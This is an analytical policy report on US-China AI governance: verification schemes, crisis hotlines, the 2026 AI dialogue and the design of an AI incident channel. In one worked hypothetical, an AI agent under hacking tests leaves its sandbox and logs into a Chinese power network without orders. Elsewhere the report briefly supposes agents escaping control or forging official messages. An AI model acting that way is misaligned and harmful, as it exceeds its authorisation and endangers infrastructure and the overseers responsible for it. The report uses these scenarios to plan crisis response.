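Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to solve this problem by destroying the chips before anyone can use them to race. It would work only if a government facing a collapse were willing to lose its own chips to stop its rival.

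### Settling disputes before anyone destroys anything

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no agreed procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but the Americans are alarmed. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies.

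The critic doubts that either government would let the other threaten so much of its economy without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and an attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a new AI was dangerous. A country could also use the threat for unrelated purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for example, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips.

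One Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought even unstructured bargaining would be an improvement if both sides could see all the research. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't address the concern that governments would refuse to sign one. The draft treaty creates a governing council, but it has only two members, so there is no majority when they disagree.

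### Who would want to sign

In Alexander's account, China accepts Plan A partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The critic thinks China may not see itself as losing. It is ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity generation and many other technologies, and its leaders may not believe that an AI lead of several months would let the United States dominate China. The author concedes that this would weaken the case that China would be interested, but adds that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

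For now, many Americans would see an agreement as giving away their lead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and should make their lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She warns that without a clear answer, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

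The AI Futures Project replies that the winner of the race probably won't have much of a lead and won't use it to slow down voluntarily. Its argument would be stronger if the two countries were only weeks apart.

A state might also sign mainly to slow its rival, then cheat. A country that was behind could catch up in secret while the leader kept its promise. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons but secretly kept developing them. Plan A makes cheating to catch up less useful, since it lets companies everywhere reach the frontier openly. But a state that had caught up could still cheat to get ahead, and the main protection is that it could hide only a small number of chips.

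Daley considers a much weaker agreement that might appeal to both sides. Each country would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them, but could make them as large as it liked. This would reduce the danger of surprise without requiring either to slow down. He thinks the agreement is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. A country that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

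### Surveillance of everyone else

Monitoring data centres could also compromise the public's privacy. *AI 2040* would make governments physically able to read the text that passes through most AI systems, and it expects almost the whole economy to depend on those systems. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, consumers would get some protection from services that keep no record of their conversations, but the plan limits these services to 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power worldwide. Another 100 million H100-equivalents could offer a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion would offer none. If companies fully used all three allowances, about a millionth of the world's AI computing power would have the strongest protection.

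The critic also points out that the threat to destroy chips would not help enforce privacy. Another participant asks why China would choose Plan A over the same deal without the privacy rules, when both governments could gain from dropping them.

The author replies that abuse would be even easier in most other plausible futures, where fewer companies and countries would control advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did. He says Plan A would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of computing power had full privacy. This substantial concession suggests the deal could work without much of the surveillance. But a later government could remove the protections, and the plan has no strong safeguard against this.

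### What transfers from nuclear inspections

Many people have suggested an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines whether each of 24 IAEA tools has a useful equivalent for AI. She does not address whether such an agency should be created.

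| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | How feasible it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collection of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports by states | Extra disclosures by developers, for example of incidents and outside audits | Medium, because companies would have to agree |
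| Complete list of nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body has the power to demand it |

The IAEA's method of comparing a state's reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources also transfers well to AI. A state that cheats has to keep all three consistent. American and Chinese researchers could begin building a database of public information for this purpose before their governments agree on anything.

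Nuclear accounting methods would only partly work for AI. Inspectors can compare the uranium that enters a plant with what leaves it, and they could count chips in a similar way. But model weights can be copied without anything going missing, and a better algorithm lets a state do more with the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe add that states could accept nuclear inspections because a visit to a power plant reveals little about their military forces. A visit to an AI data centre might reveal much more.

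The IAEA also has a different political role, which is mainly to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not make them. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, and accept its inspections only at civilian sites that they volunteer. An AI agreement would have to restrain these two countries first. The arms treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other are closer precedents.

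### Where the two governments stand

The official American strategy favours speed. The White House's AI plan is called "Winning the Race", and former White House adviser David Sacks said "every month counts" because China was so close behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

China talks more about international governance. In mid-2026 its top diplomat said Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The organisation might one day host negotiations about limits, but proposing it does not commit China to accepting limits.

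By September, fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised against either expecting a slowdown or ruling one out. The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the agreement does not limit how fast either country develops AI.

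## Warning channels and crisis talks

Washington and Beijing can agree on a warning channel more easily than on limits to AI, because a channel doesn't require either to slow down or admit inspectors. It lets one government quickly tell the other what has happened and what it plans to do, but the other may not answer or believe the message.

### What crisis lines have done

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to set up a direct link the following June. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, so each side had a written text and time to translate it.

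The link was first used in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, President Johnson sent aircraft to the scene. He used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why he had sent them, because Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could see them coming. Crisis lines are most useful in cases like this, when one side can see what the other is doing but may misread it.

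In 1988 the two governments also opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which exchange standard notices, such as notices of missile tests. Staff work day and night and handle so many routine messages that they know the system works before a crisis begins. In 2013 the governments added notices about cyber incidents. The Obama administration used this channel in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Moscow received the message but continued to deny interfering.

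American officials have often had more trouble getting China to answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American embassy tried for hours to reach senior officials in Beijing while China held the crew. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

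These refusals were political decisions, so better equipment would not have prevented them. Beijing also suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Some Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver, because they think the lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Beijing could object to an AI channel for the same reason if it thought the channel made reckless American development safer.

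### From Woodside to the White House

Official talks on AI began with a meeting between President Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) described the discussion as candid and constructive.

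People who attended, however, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A Chinese account of talks in August 2024 mentioned a second round, which did not take place before Biden left office.

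Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, a much broader promise. Under the actual agreement, a state can still use AI to interpret radar and satellite warnings, and a leader with only minutes to decide might have little else to rely on. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that a complete ban on AI in these systems would be unrealistic.

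Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but found little interest. Interest grew in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. American officials considered an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. On 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

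Each side doubted the other's motives for talking. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. Daniel Remler, an American official who took part in the Geneva talks, doubted Chinese claims to have no interest in AGI. The Los Angeles Times noted that in earlier negotiations Beijing had repeatedly said it was behind and used this to win concessions.

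The idea of a channel became a formal proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan's New York headquarters and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks. The controls had helped to derail the Geneva meeting, so leaving them out made progress easier but left the dispute over them unresolved.

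China's commerce ministry later said that Bessent and He would lead the AI dialogue as part of the existing trade talks and had already held its first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The arrangement gives the dialogue two senior officials who meet often, but also ties AI safety to trade. If the trade truce ends in January 2027 without a replacement, the AI dialogue could stop too.

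Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and Trump said they should keep talking because AI concerned the future of humanity. Two days later Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and would not slow down, CBS News reported. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added. Tests of public models suggest a smaller lead of about three to eight months.

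### What the two governments agreed in September

Both governments published the results of the summit on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua, the news agency of China's State Council (its cabinet), published the Chinese text in *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the US reach an eight-point consensus", 2026).

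| | White House | Xinhua, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agreed to establish a China-US artificial intelligence dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" | "The next dialogue will be held in November this year" |
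| The channel | They "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They "agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents" |

The texts match closely, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. Neither defines an incident, requires anyone to report one, sets a deadline or names an office to receive warnings. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) also found it unclear what the two sides would tell each other.

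The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but China's text uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's statement that Xi seemed to like the new name, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The different names could cause trouble in an emergency. A Chinese duty officer who received a warning of an "SI incident" might think that Washington had lost control of an AI far more capable than people, when in fact an ordinary program had misbehaved.

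According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China also said the two armed forces would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication. Officers would probably use a military line if, for example, an AI-controlled drone strayed towards a warship. The governments will have to decide which line to use when a civilian company's AI agent enters a military network.

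### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public description of what Washington wanted from the dialogue. It should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the channel would give them a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue.

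Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, days after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. In the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI "always under human control", and Trump lists super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The account does not mention the incident channel, a session of the AI dialogue or military decisions.

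Bessent described a more specific understanding. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, pointed out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding.

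If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders extended the principle agreed in Lima well beyond nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise is easy to deny or reinterpret. "Involved" could mean that a person chooses each target, or that someone approved the whole operation a week earlier. "Major" could exclude a cyberattack or the interception of a single drone. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

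It is unclear whether the dialogue's November session was held. Yang and Wang do not mention one, and neither government appears to have published a date, a list of participants or any result by early December. The session may have been held privately. Bessent and He, who head the dialogue, both attended the leaders' meeting, and Washington may have counted that meeting as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that this was what the White House meant. There is no public evidence that the November talks produced a definition of an incident, a contact list or a working line. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

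### What a working channel needs

American experts disagree about what the talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants them to produce safety agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo prefers a mechanism for managing crises. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses both views. Triolo's aim seems more realistic for now, because the two governments have already agreed to create a channel and Trump has ruled out slowing down.

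Even a simple channel needs an agreed trigger so that each side knows when to use it. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings, an American research institute, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would have met Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's. Neither would have covered the Medicare breach, which happened in Australia.

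A low threshold would produce many warnings about minor events, and officials might stop taking them seriously. A high threshold would give the staff little practice, and they might learn of an intrusion only after it had done damage. The governments could use two levels, with a weekly summary of minor incidents and an immediate message for dangerous ones. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

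The warning must then reach someone who can act on it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket that Russian radar operators saw as a possible missile attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. An AI channel would therefore need deputies for each contact, a list of the power companies, banks and military units that staff might have to call, and named offices that are open day and night. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so it is usually night in one capital during the other's working day.

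Duty officers also need permission to acknowledge a message without waiting for a political decision. They could reply "received, we are checking", which would show the sender that the line is working without admitting anything. Otherwise, an official in Beijing who feared making a mistake might stay silent until the leadership had met, and Washington could interpret the silence as hostility.

Diplomats alone could not judge whether an agent had escaped or what it might do next. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. CAISI, which already tests Chinese models, would be an obvious candidate on the American side. The staff would need a shared vocabulary in English and Chinese, since even "incident" could mean anything from a failed test to a disaster.

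The two governments would also have to know that a message was genuine. A hacker, or an agent that had broken into a government network, might send a false warning or imitate an official's voice. They could exchange cryptographic keys in person and sign every message, so that each government could detect forgeries. Keeping the secret keys on machines with no internet connection would make them harder to steal. For the most serious warnings, the recipient could also call back on a separate line. A valid signature shows who sent a message but not whether it is true.

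Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of. Triolo therefore thinks each country would first need a system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. Otherwise, a Chinese company might try to solve the problem quietly to avoid punishment, and an American one might wait for its lawyers.

Officials would also have to protect sensitive details, which Triolo considers important to the channel's survival. A warning may reveal a company's methods, a victim's weaknesses or how an intelligence agency discovered the problem. If an agent got in through an unknown software flaw, a full description would help the victim close it, but the victim's government could also use that description to attack anyone else with the same software. The governments could agree to send only what the recipient needed to stop the immediate danger, and the rest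 after the software's maker had released a fix.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for warnings and review incidents afterwards. Officials would coordinate it, with separate groups for technical experts, companies and cybersecurity specialists. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular, topics are narrow and each side benefits. But a narrow agenda does not guarantee that talks will continue in a crisis. China suspended the maritime meetings in 2022, and they resumed in 2024.

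### One incident, from discovery to reply

Suppose that an American company is testing an agent's hacking ability one January. It discovers that the agent has left the test environment and logged into the network of an electricity company in China. Nobody told it to do this. If everything worked well, the next 12 hours might go as follows:

| Washington time | Beijing time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
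| Tuesday 14:00 | Wednesday 03:00 | The AI company finds the login, stops every copy of the agent it can reach and preserves the logs |
| 17:00 | 06:00 | It reports the incident to the American duty office |
| 19:00 | 08:00 | Government technicians confirm the report, and officials decide that the incident meets the agreed trigger |
| 20:00 | 09:00 | Washington sends a signed warning |
| 20:15 | 09:15 | The Chinese duty officer checks the signature and acknowledges the warning |
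| 22:00 | 11:00 | The electricity company blocks the stolen account, then finds an unknown program on another machine |
| Wednesday 02:00 | 15:00 | Beijing confirms the login and asks whether the agent also installed the program |

The warning at 20:00 should be short. It would give the time of the login, the network and account involved, and what the AI company had done to stop the agent. Washington would also state that nobody had ordered the intrusion, admit what it did not yet know and say when it would send more information. It could tell the electricity company how to block the agent without describing the software flaw the agent had used.

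Answering Beijing's question could be much harder than sending the first message. If the agent's logs show that it installed the program, Washington can say so and explain how to remove it. If they do not, a criminal, another country or an American intelligence agency may have put it there. If it was an American agency, Washington would have to reveal a spying operation, lie or refuse to answer, and any of these could make Beijing doubt that the original login was an accident.

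This timetable is optimistic. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. Even a one-day delay might be too long here, because the electricity company could find the intruder first. If Beijing had already publicly called the login an attack, it would find it harder to accept an innocent explanation.

A Chinese company's agent could also enter an American network. The main delay might then come between the company and Beijing's duty office, especially if officials had to ask senior leaders before admitting that a Chinese AI had escaped control. The two governments could find such delays in advance by rehearsing invented incidents and recording how long each step took.

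### Whether to believe a warning

Beijing would have reason to doubt an American message that an intrusion was an accident, because an attacker could send the same message. The message can be more convincing if it arrives before Beijing has noticed the intrusion. It then gives Beijing a chance to stop the intruder, which a real attacker would usually want to avoid.

Suppose Beijing initially thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. It expects Washington to give early warning of 70% of accidents, but to falsely report only 10% of attacks as accidents in the same way. Among 100 accidents and 100 attacks, Beijing would receive 70 honest warnings and ten false ones, so an early warning would raise its estimate of the chance that the intrusion was an accident to about 88%.

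An explanation that comes after Beijing complains is much weaker evidence. If Washington would call the intrusion an accident in 90% of real accidents and 60% of attacks, that explanation would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

A reliable channel would also make silence look more suspicious. On the same figures, Beijing would receive no early warning of 30 accidents and 90 attacks, so the chance that an unreported intrusion was an accident would fall to 25%. But Washington might not know about the intrusion, because the company responsible can take weeks to notice, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. If the governments set up the channel before companies can monitor their agents well, they may mistake some undiscovered accidents for attacks. They could reduce this risk by agreeing that either side may ask about an intrusion before drawing conclusions.

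Technical details that the recipient can check are more persuasive than a denial. For example, Washington could identify an account that the agent used but Beijing had not yet noticed, and Chinese investigators could look for it in their own records. Finding it would show that the Americans knew about the intrusion, but not that the intrusion was unintentional, because an attacker would know these details too.

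Governments have used private channels to deceive before. In 1962, Soviet leaders sent assurances that they were giving Cuba only defensive weapons through Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer who regularly carried messages to Robert Kennedy. Bolshakov may have believed the assurances himself, so his sincerity was not evidence that they were true. The Kennedys lost trust in him, but Robert Kennedy's talks with the Soviet ambassador later helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

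An AI channel could be misused in several ways:

- *Disguising an attack.* A state could report its own operation as an accident, hoping to delay retaliation while the operation continued.
- *Causing a shutdown.* A false warning that a dangerous agent had entered a rival's data centres might persuade the rival to switch them off.
- *Collecting intelligence.* A state could report a minor intrusion and use the reply to learn what the other side's security systems had detected.

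The recipient can limit the damage from a false warning by checking it before taking any step that would set it back, and by keeping its replies narrow. A state that lied would also risk being ignored when it next had a real emergency. That risk is a good reason to be honest in a long rivalry, but a weaker one for a government that expects a few weeks' advantage to decide the AI race. A false warning that shut down a rival's training run for ten days would therefore be most tempting when the two states were almost level.

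An honest warning has drawbacks too. A government that reports an escaped agent reveals that it has an agent capable of escaping, and perhaps how good the agent is at hacking. A state with a covert AI project would have to expose the project to warn anyone about it. The channel will therefore probably work best for accidents at known companies and be used least for those at secret state laboratories.

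### Unofficial talks

The two governments met only occasionally, but experts from both countries kept talking through Track II dialogues, in which participants do not represent their governments. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and Brookings have held one on AI and international security since October 2019. By June 2026, they had completed 14 rounds and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues.

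The work on terminology could help officials directly, because American and Chinese duty officers who define "loss of control" the same way are less likely to misunderstand each other in a crisis. Participants can also discuss ideas without committing their governments to them. Sun suggests that scholars and retired officers could examine whether other powerful weapons need the same human control as nuclear ones, a subject on which official talks might quickly stall.

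Chinese experts have identified some of the same dangers as American experts. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, warns that governments may increasingly mistake the failure of an AI system for hostile intent. The centre recommends starting the official dialogue with misuse by people outside governments, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats, because the two countries' interests are closest there. Its scholars also propose that the countries run joint or parallel exercises on AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China.

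Parallel exercises might be the easiest to arrange, since the two countries could each work through the same invented incident at home and then compare decisions. They could show, for instance, that American officials would expect a reply within an hour while Chinese officials would need a day. But unofficial experts cannot order a ministry to answer the phone, and Chinese participants may have little freedom to depart from their government's position. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments themselves need a habit of talking. The governments could begin by testing the line every day, as Washington and Moscow tested theirs with harmless texts.
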